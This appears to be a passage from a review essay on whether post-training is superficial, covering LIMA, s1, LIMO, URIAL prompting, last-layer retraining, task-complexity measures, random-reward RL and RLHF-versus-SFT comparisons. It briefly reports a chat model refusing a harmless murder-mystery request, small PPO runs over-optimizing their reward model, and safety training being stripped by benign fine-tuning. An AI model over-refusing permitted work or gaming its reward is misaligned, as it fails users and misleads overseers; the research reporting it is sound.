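On math, GPT-4o, given the same judging prompt that Zhou and colleagues used, overwhelmingly chose the model that was wrong 85 percent of the time. A model can therefore get a high preference score in LIMA's test and still be very poor at math. On the multi-step questions, the judge favored the more accurate model, so preference is not always misleading.

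Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". The corollary does fail for these tasks if a model is sufficiently tuned only when more examples would no longer improve it. It is less clear that the hypothesis itself fails. Raghavendra and colleagues summarize it as the claim that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely". Also, a model that solves more problems after training on 7,500 examples may have learned a new skill or become more reliable at using one it already had.

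Some of their results support the second explanation. Models that started out better at a task stayed better at every dataset size, and larger models improved faster, as one would expect if the examples were drawing on pretraining. They also wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining cutoff. The base model answered 8 of the 100 direct questions correctly. After training on older multi-step questions, with no text about the events, it answered 32, so it must have guessed better or used knowledge it already had.

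However, post-training did more than extract knowledge. When Raghavendra and colleagues used SFT to teach both versions the events, the version that had already had multi-step training answered 55 of the harder, two-step questions correctly, compared with 37 for the base model. The earlier training had made the model better at learning and using new facts.

This is evidence that the stages after pretraining matter, but not that reward modeling does. They trained only with SFT and left the effect of RLHF to future work. If the hypothesis understates what later training does, the part it misses may come from demonstrations.

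### Reasoning from about 1,000 traces

In late 2024 and early 2025, developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to do this through large-scale reinforcement learning. Two projects then produced similar behavior with about as many training examples as LIMA used.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, write out its working for each. They kept 1,000 difficult and varied examples and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also used budget forcing, which sometimes meant blocking the model from ending its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The model would often then check its answer.

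In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. Both teams tested their models on AIME 2024, a competition of 30 hard problems for high school students, and on 500 problems from an easier set called MATH.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, measured by Muennighoff and colleagues | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 |
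| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, measured by Ye and colleagues | none added | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 |

The AIME scores should be read with caution. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so budget forcing gained only two problems, and the two teams' scores for the same starting model differ by 10 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran a different reasoning model on AIME 2024 more than 20 times, and its score ranged from 56.7 to 80.0. The gains from 1,000 examples are too large for this variation to explain, particularly since MATH scores also rose, but it could explain smaller differences. For example, training on all 59,000 of the s1 examples gave 53.3, against 50.0 for the chosen 1,000, but the confidence interval for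 the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set.

Both teams explain the gains much as Zhou and colleagues would, arguing that pretraining had already exposed Qwen to a great deal of reasoning and that the examples activated it. Two findings support this. A checker judged only 53.6 percent of the s1 example answers correct, so the model was learning a way of working more than facts or results. When Ye and colleagues trained on 100,000 ordinary math solutions instead, the AIME score fell to 6.5, below where the model had started. The improvement seems to have come from the long traces, with their frequent checking.

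Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 examples. This older model has the same size and architecture but saw less math and code in pretraining. It scored 10.0 on AIME and 60.4 on MATH. This is the best evidence in either study that the examples work only on a model with the right pretraining.

But both projects started from models that had already been through post-training, so the difference between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the older Qwen may reflect both pretraining and post-training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the s1 result as showing that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights", but the experiment shows only that it was latent in the post-trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

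DeepSeek's 800,000 examples also produced an AIME score about 15 points higher than either small dataset did. Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

### Feedback inside the examples

Like the comparisons in RLHF, 1,000 examples contain far too little information to account for the finished model's knowledge. The small-data results, from LIMA in 2023 to the reasoning models of 2025, therefore consistently show that a strong pretrained model is necessary and that turning it into an assistant of some kind can take little data.

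The s1 and LIMO results are weaker evidence on whether anyone could have done without rewards, because the examples often came from a model trained with them. Gemini wrote every trace in the first s1 dataset, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek R1. LIMO's solutions came partly from people and partly from models, including R1 and a model distilled from it. R1 learned its method through large-scale reinforcement learning, and a few hundred transcripts were then enough to pass that method on. Most of R1's reward came from answers that a program could check, so the method did not come from human comparisons, but it does show how training with a reward can contribute to a model whose own developers used only SFT.

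Models trained on ChatGPT's answers can learn behavior that came from RLHF. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT answers, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. OpenAI had trained that behavior with human feedback, and the imitation models acquired it without any new human comparisons. Anyone who measured the value of reward modeling by removing it from the imitation models' training would therefore find no difference and miss its earlier contribution.

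Examples written by people can also carry human feedback. Readers had upvoted the Stack Exchange answers in LIMA's training set, and the Reddit stories came from the most upvoted posts. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own answers in the tone of a helpful AI assistant, a few months after millions of people had learned from ChatGPT what one sounded like. Their idea of that tone probably came partly from RLHF, though nobody can say how much.

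Reward modeling can also affect pretraining data. Gudibande and colleagues could gather ChatGPT conversations without using OpenAI's service because users had posted so many on the web. Developers collect pretraining text from the web, so a later base model may have been trained on thousands of answers that a reward model helped to shape. If researchers tune such a model on 1,000 examples and attribute the rest of its performance to pretraining, they will credit pretraining with some of the reward model's effect.

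## How little information turns a base model into an assistant

LIMA's 1,000 examples carried perhaps 170 kilobytes of new information, and the base model still had to train on them. Other researchers have looked for smaller changes. The simplest leaves the weights alone and puts text before the user's question, so that the base model continues a document in which an assistant is already answering questions well.

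### Prompting instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how often post-training changes the next token. They had a chat model, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, answer questions by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's choice. Over 1,000 questions, the two models' top choices matched 77.7 percent of the time, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Most of the facts in the answers fell at positions where the models agreed.

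The share of tokens outside the top three was about as small for two chat models trained with SFT but not RLHF, so the count can't show what a reward model added.

The 8 percent figure also understates the effect of post-training. Many tokens are easy for any competent model to predict, such as the second half of "cartoon" in an answer about Superman, so two unrelated models would presumably agree on them too. The base model was also always continuing the chat model's text. On its own, it would often repeat the question or invent new ones. In a 300-token answer, 8 percent is 24 tokens, and a single one near the start can decide whether the model answers or refuses.

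Still, the result suggested that a base model might need only a good prompt to act as an assistant. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions to an assistant followed by three questions with answers. One question asks for common types of renewable energy, and another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The third asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer declines to help and suggests getting advice. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long. Since Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt can contain at most about 15,000 bits of information, or just under 2 kilobytes.

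GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 hostile requests on safety. On a five-point scale, Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare question-and-answer template and 4.74 with URIAL. Its official chat version, trained with RLHF, scored 4.67. With URIAL, the base Mistral 7B also outscored its SFT version, 4.63 to 4.44, but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored below its RLHF version, 4.33 to 4.47. When people compared the 70B base model with URIAL to the 70B chat model on 100 requests, they called 75.1 percent of the pairs ties, preferred URIAL in 16.5 percent and the chat model in 8.4 percent.

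The chat model sometimes lost because it was too cautious. When asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, it declined and suggested a scavenger hunt. URIAL also draws on RLHF. Lin and colleagues modeled its answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, because people found that style more appealing, and they suspected that those models' habit of answering in lists came from reward models trained on human feedback. They did not recommend replacing fine-tuning with URIAL for coding, math or agentic tasks.

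*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models, each prompted with URIAL, to their developers' fine-tuned versions. It used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs, four of which appear here.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
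|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat fine-tuning on first answers only with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. Its score barely changed between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, while the fine-tuned score rose by about 1.6 points. The finding that a prompt could match fine-tuning therefore seems to have depended partly on how good fine-tuning was in 2023.

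The gap on follow-ups is large partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn examples to the URIAL prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, still short of the fine-tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped raising first-answer scores somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data kept improving the models up to 4,000 examples, the most the researchers tried. It also improved answers to follow-up questions, even though the training examples contained no follow-ups.

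Part of URIAL's apparent effect came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With settings like these and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score was sensitive to these settings, while the fine-tuned version did about equally well under all of them.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples to test what the base model learned from them. Removing the questions and keeping the answers barely changed Mistral's score, which fell from 6.99 to 6.94. Pairing each question with an answer from an unrelated category cut the score to 4.13, well below the 6.52 Mistral got with no examples. The prompt seems mainly to show the model what a good answer looks like, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

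### Retraining only the last layer

Chat models may also differ from base models in ways that a short prompt can't reproduce. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two kinds of change by where in the network they occur. The last layer multiplies the network's internal state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Changing the matrix can affect which tokens score highest in a given state, but it can't affect how the model combines information from different parts of the text.

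Chen and colleagues froze everything in the base Llama 2 model except this matrix. They then trained the matrix, by minimizing KL divergence, so that the model's next-token probabilities would match Llama 2 Chat's on the same text. If post-training only changed the model's wording, the result should behave like the chat model.

| Test | Model size | Base model | New last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
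| Grade-school math, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Grade-school math, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new layer recovered all of the chat model's gains on safety and on a test of toxic text. On average, it recovered 58 percent of the gain on math and 78 percent on truthfulness, although the truthfulness figure was much higher for the smaller model than for the larger one.

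One of the math problems shows what was missing. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new last layer, it wrote out the steps as the chat model would and correctly found $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Given the chat model's answer up to that point, the base model would have written an 8 instead of the 6. A count like the one by Lin and colleagues would treat this as one more token on which the models differ, but it determines whether the final answer is right.

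The last layer of Llama 2 7B holds 131 million numbers, about 260 megabytes at 16 bits each. Chen and colleagues also trained it on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing, with up to 1,000 questions from each. The result therefore shows where in the network a change can be made, but gives little evidence of how much information the change contains. It also doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, because the trained layer copies the behavior of a chat model that had gone through both.

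Safety training was easy both to copy and to remove. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on an apparently harmless dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 96 percent. Chen and colleagues had stored the chat model's preferences in a separate linear layer applied to its output scores. Attaching this layer cut the rate to 8 percent, while adding the URIAL prompt cut it only to 93 percent.

### Counting the bits a base model lacks

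The length of a prompt, the number of training examples and the number of retrained parameters all seem to measure how much a base model needs, but they can't be compared directly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues, converts them to a single unit. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs, such as grade-school math problems, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

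C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

If the program can also use the weights θ of a model, the complexity becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest such program when θ is free

The difference between C(T, δ) and C(T, δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. Solving 90 percent of grade-school math problems from scratch presumably takes a very long program, since it would have to understand English. Given a good language model, a short program might be enough. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small.

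No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote three kinds of programs and measured their lengths. Some carried a prompt, some carried examples for fine-tuning the model before it answered, and some carried the weights of a small add-on to the network. The length included the Python script and everything it carried, but not standard software libraries.

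The prompts and examples were compressed using the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

The pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the math problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. Most of the program was probably overhead, because the script for a prompting method takes 3,704 bits by itself. If the program used such a method, as most of the shortest ones did, its compressed prompt took only about 650 bits. OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons for summarization could have carried about 100 times as much information as that prompt.

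Results on other tasks were similar. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4 for English to French. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, every model reached its best score with a program of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared versions of the same network at different stages of training. The best score any of their programs reached on math with Olmo3-7B was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pretraining. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6 to 68.5 percent. The random network's IFEval score is presumably so high because nonsense can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas". These are the clearest figures available for how much pretraining contributes when the same search for programs follows it.

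But the pretrained models needed fairly long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for math and 25 million for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little. So post-training cut the length needed by a factor of roughly 500 on math and 2,500 on IFEval. It also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the best math score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent.

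Before post-training, SmolLM3 needed a program of 50 billion bits to reach its best math score. That is about the size of the whole model, so the program must have replaced all its weights. A much shorter program may well reach the same score.

The fall in program length may be partly an artifact of the post-training data, which for both models included the training questions for the math test or synthetic versions of them, and examples modeled on IFEval's rules. A post-trained model needs little further instruction on a task it has been trained on. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

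### What the definition settles

Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the finding but say it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because under the new definition a task can need few bits for one score and many more for a higher one. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent on math with a program of about 151 kilobytes. Much longer programs hardly improved on this, so a near-perfect score may need far more information.

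They also reply to researchers who measure fine-tuning by the size of the change in the weights. An earlier project had compressed this change to about 1 bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The math training set takes only 30 million bits, so a program could contain the whole dataset, redo the fine-tuning and still be 100 times shorter. Retraining the last layer, as Chen and colleagues did, gave programs that were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives. This is a fair criticism of using the last layer to measure information, but Chen and colleagues were asking what kind of change post-training makes.

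The definition does not specify how short a program must be, or how high its score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose these thresholds, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it also means that no single result could show the hypothesis to be false, because a critic and a defender could accept the same curve and still disagree about what counts as short.

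Every measured length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. Nobody has measured C(T, δ), the complexity without a model, because that would require writing the best possible math solver from scratch. These tasks are very plausibly complex without a model, but that remains an assumption.

### Reinforcement learning with almost no signal

Reinforcement learning also worked with surprisingly little information in experiments where the rewards came from a program that checks answers, not a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one problem, attempted over and over, could match training on thousands. It concludes that the reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model". The reward only measured whether the model got that one problem right, so the model can't have learned much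 from it except which of its existing methods to use more often.

Shao and colleagues went further and assigned rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, reports that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. About three-quarters of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were right. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

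Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposed cause is clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much an update can change an answer's probability. With random rewards, clipping may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case was reasoning in the style of computer code.

Another proposal is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) introduced a generator of new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards shift the model from reasoning toward recalling memorized answers.

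*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as an explanation for its results because none of its training datasets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The list doesn't rule out contamination, since web text can contain copies of a problem under another name. The paper also describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. Another study in the review found gains on models other than Qwen and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

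*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure a model's dormant ability. If these rewards improve the model, the improvement must come from behavior that its prompts already elicit. The prompt matters even when its content is meaningless. Training OLMo-2 on random tokens with a math instruction had a sharply different effect from training it on random tokens alone, and the same contrast appeared in Qwen and Llama models.

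These results suggest that RLHF developers could test what a reward model contributed by training the same policy against shuffled scores and seeing how much of the gain remains. The closest case involving human preferences is OpenAI's 2019 sign-reversal bug, where the content of the reward clearly mattered.

### Access, reliability and the search for short programs

None of the experiments with prompts, last layers or short programs compares two models that differ only in whether they were trained with a reward model. Llama 2 Chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF. Olmo 3's post-training included SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the 500-fold fall in program length measures their combined effect. The studies show that a base model needs little information to do well on a test, but not whether comparisons or demonstrations are the better way to supply it.

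Even when an ability takes little information to reach, a model may not use it dependably. In tests by Chen and colleagues, URIAL used less than 2 kilobytes to cut Llama 2 7B's harmful answers from 66 to 7 percent, while the chat model's rate was 0 percent. The definition of task complexity allows for this difference, because a developer can set the target score at 99.9 percent instead of 93. But none of the tasks that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured was about safety, and their scores are averages over a fixed set of inputs, whereas hostile users look for inputs that get harmful answers.

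The small-data approach does especially badly at teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on LIMA's examples raised its rate of harmful answers to 84 percent, presumably because it learned to answer requests in general and saw very few refusals. A small set of good answers doesn't contain enough information to make a model refuse reliably, even though the base model can write a refusal. A more suitable prompt did much better with far less text, so the examples' content matters more than their number.

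A short program may also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of producing it. To make their training data for IFEval, they used a version of Olmo3-32B trained with reinforcement learning to write 10 answers to each of 15,000 prompts. A checker discarded the wrong ones, leaving 37,000 examples. This search used a trained model and a source of reward, and neither counts toward the program's length.

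The change that training with a reward model finds might fit in a few kilobytes, but we couldn't tell from its length whether the developer could have found it without the reward model. A safe's combination is short too, but that doesn't help someone who has to try every number. Where no program can check an answer, as with the explanation of the moon landing, people have to judge which answers are better, and a reward model lets developers apply those judgments to millions of new answers.

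## What a learned reward adds to imitation

Few experiments compare models that have the same pretraining and SFT and differ only in whether they were then trained against a reward model. OpenAI ran one on summaries in 2020 and another on general requests in 2022, and an open-source group repeated the first in 2024. In all three, judges preferred the best models trained on a learned reward over those given only SFT, by margins too wide to be chance. The cause of these margins is less clear, because answer length, the choice of judges and the quality of the examples all affected them.

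### Summaries better than the examples

The supervised models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained on about 117,000 Reddit posts, each paired with its writer's own short summary. OpenAI's team then trained some of these models further against a reward model fitted to the 64,832 comparisons. In the main test, labelers chose the better of a model's summary and the writer's own.

A supervised model with about 13 billion parameters won 43 percent of these comparisons. A feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61 percent, and one with 6.7 billion won about 70 percent. On this task, adding the learned reward raised the win rate more than making the pretrained model ten times larger.

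A model that wrote exactly as the posters did would win half the time, so 43 percent is close to the best that imitation could be expected to do. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top mark to 20 percent of the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries, 23 percent of the posters' and 45 percent of the feedback model's. So SFT had brought the model almost to the level of its examples, and training with the reward model took it well past them. The largest gain was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included.

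Part of that gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit. To correct for this, the team fitted a formula that predicted labelers' choices from which models wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's win rate against the posters' summaries dropped by about 5 points, to 65 percent. The team estimates that length explains about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The correction may remove some real improvement, because a summary that covers more of the post usually needs more words.

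Copying does not explain the rest. The 2019 models had learned to copy whole sentences, but 46 percent of the word pairs in the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries also appeared in the post, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 49 percent.

The team also had the models summarize news articles, which it had not trained them to do. The table shows average ratings for summaries by models with 6.7 billion parameters and for two kinds of summary that no model wrote.

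| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown example summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries, then feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

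After SFT on Reddit posts, the model was slightly worse at summarizing news than a pretrained model with good examples in its prompt. Training on feedback about Reddit posts then raised its rating by 0.84 points, close to that of a model trained on news summaries. Some of this gain also came from longer summaries. The team's estimates of how much each model's rating rose per 100 extra characters imply that the extra 48 characters were worth 0.18 to 0.42 points, or a fifth to a half of the gain. The rest is still evidence that the reward model had learned something about good summaries in general, and that SFT had mostly learned how Reddit users write them.

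### The open reproduction

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 pipeline from OpenAI's published data. They used Pythia, a family of open base models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size four times with different random seeds. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, as the judge instead of people.

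GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries above the posters' nearly 80 percent of the time. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, but they also won more often at every summary length. The 2020 pattern therefore held with a new base model, new code and a new judge.

The smallest models were less reliable. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimized their reward model and began running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from those two runs less than 20 percent of the time. Someone who trained only one small model might easily have concluded that the reward model did harm.

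Huang and colleagues also repeated the token count that Lin and colleagues used on chat models. Most tokens in the trained models' summaries were the ones the base model ranked as most likely, and the tokens that differed clustered at the beginning and the end. They conclude that the ability to summarize arguably comes mostly from pretraining. The reward model could still have improved the summaries a lot, because the opening words of a 40-token summary largely determine what the rest will cover.

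### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT in steps

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3 on a wide range of requests from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training. Labelers ranked InstructGPT, which was trained against the reward model, highest, followed by the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a prefix of examples that prompted it to follow instructions, and finally plain GPT-3.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Each of these models trained on about a million examples, while the SFT model trained on about 13,000 prompts. The last column of the next table converts each win rate p into a gap between Bradley-Terry scores, log(p/(1 − p)).

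| Rival to InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT preferred | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% | 1.32 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% | 1.27 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 1.01 |
| GPT-3 with a prefix | 71% | 0.90 |

The step from the SFT model to InstructGPT is 1.01 points, or 59 percent of the 1.73 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but that probably overstates its share because the gaps don't quite add up. FLAN won 29.8 percent of its comparisons with the SFT model, which puts it 0.86 points behind. Adding InstructGPT's 1.01-point lead over the SFT model predicts that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 78 percent. The T0 figures fall short by a similar amount. Direct comparisons between distant models seem to show smaller gaps than the sum of the steps between them, so the step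 from GPT-3 to the SFT model was probably larger than subtraction suggests. Correcting for a shortfall of the same size lowers the reward stage's share to about 40 percent.

A rough calculation from noisy win rates suggests that, as judged by labelers, the reward model contributed about 40 to 60 percent of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and SFT contributed the rest. The more famous result is that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it can't separate the two effects because the small model had been through both stages.

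GPT-3 did surprisingly well with the prefix. InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 about as often as it beat the SFT model, and the first win rate has a margin of error of 4 points, so these two numbers alone don't show that SFT was better than a good prompt. SFT ranks above prompting in other comparisons, which tested each model against the SFT model. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

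Reward model scores also determined which saved version of the SFT model was used. Both comparison models had therefore benefited a little from the human rankings before the test, so the margins may slightly understate what the rankings contributed.

Training against the reward model did not improve everything. Labelers read the models' continuations of passages that might lead to toxic text. The SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but labelers also liked them least and found that they followed poorly from the passages. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model was writing very short or broken continuations.

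### Why comparisons might teach more than demonstrations

Both OpenAI projects trained their models on written examples before using any comparisons, so it is not obvious why the comparisons added so much. Researchers have offered several explanations, and the published data allow at least a partial check on each.

One advantage of a learned reward is that the comparisons it is trained on mark errors. SFT trains a model to give a high probability to every token in the example. The loss for inventing a fact is no greater than the loss for picking an unexpected synonym, and the model learns from a bad example as readily as from a good one. Bad examples are common. In the 2020 news dataset, the highlights came from the news sites themselves, and labelers often rated them below the first three sentences of the article. The team looked into 20 cases where the highlights scored at least 3 points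 lower. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. A model that imitated these highlights perfectly would learn to add facts it had no source for.

If imitation teaches a model what people value, then people should tend to prefer whichever of two summaries the supervised model gives the higher probability. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) tested this on pairs of summaries written by its 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. The model's probabilities matched the labelers' choices 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The reward model matched them 70 percent of the time, about as often as the labelers matched one another. On pairs written by the feedback-trained model, the supervised model's probabilities matched 47 percent of the time and the reward model 62 percent.

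Summary length puts the supervised model at a slight disadvantage in this test. Every additional token lowers a summary's probability, so the model favored the shorter of two summaries about 74 percent of the time, while labelers leaned toward the longer one. But always choosing the longer summary agreed with labelers only 57 percent of the time, so the reward model must have learned a good deal besides length.

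The reward model could also detect errors that involve only a few words. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher about 97 percent of the time. Reward models can still miss such errors. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a poster woken by their mother's loud television took revenge by playing a pop song so loudly that the walls shook. The 1-billion-parameter PPO model's summary said the mother "woke me up with a loud racket that vibrated the walls", wrongly blaming her for shaking the walls. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave this summary 1.33, compared with 1.34 for the poster's own accurate summary and −3.99 for the SFT model's. The SFT summary was also inaccurate, so its low score was at least partly justified.

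A second explanation is that people compare complete outputs from models, including the models' characteristic mistakes. During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, and a small mistake can leave it in a position unlike anything in its training. In the 2020 dataset, 56 percent of the comparisons were between two models' summaries, and the rest were between a model's summary and the poster's. About 23 percent included a summary from a policy already trained against an earlier reward model, so people could mark down faults that reinforcement learning had introduced.

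Avoiding accumulated errors probably explains little of the 2020 result. Small mistakes have little room to accumulate in a 48-token summary, and the team expected the advantage to matter most for long texts. An experiment could settle the question by training one reward model on comparisons of the policy's own outputs and another on the same number of comparisons of outputs from another source. The 2019 work on collecting labels during training came close to this experiment and found a benefit for summaries but none for style.

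The third explanation is the 2017 argument that people can judge work they could not have done. This was clearly true of backflips but is doubtful for summaries, partly because of the 2020 team's own data. To test the reward model, the team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, and other labelers preferred the edited version about 84 percent of the time. Labelers could evidently write better summaries than the ones in the dataset, given something to start from.

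It is also unclear whether comparing summaries was much quicker than writing them. The team reports that the training comparisons took thousands of hours. At 3,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly three minutes, because labelers first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post, then read the post and made a choice. Someone could write a summary of 40-odd tokens in roughly that time. A fair test would have required the trained labelers to spend the same number of hours writing summaries, and the team to fine-tune a model on them. The team acknowledges this and says it was prohibitively expensive. The 61 percent and 43 percent results therefore compare feedback from trained, paid labelers with imitation of whatever Reddit users wrote, and some of the gap comes from the difference between those two groups of people.

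Comparisons have a clearer advantage when writing takes much longer than reading. A contractor can read and rank four long answers to a legal question in a fraction of the time it would take to write another. Even then, Ouyang and colleagues are not sure that rankings are the best use of labelers. They suggest that edits to the model's answers, or written criticism, might convey more information.

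### Were the judges and the baselines fair?

In both OpenAI projects, the labelers whose choices trained the reward model also judged the finished policy. If they liked a confident tone, the reward model would learn to score it highly, the policy would adopt it, and the labelers would then report an improvement that others might not see.

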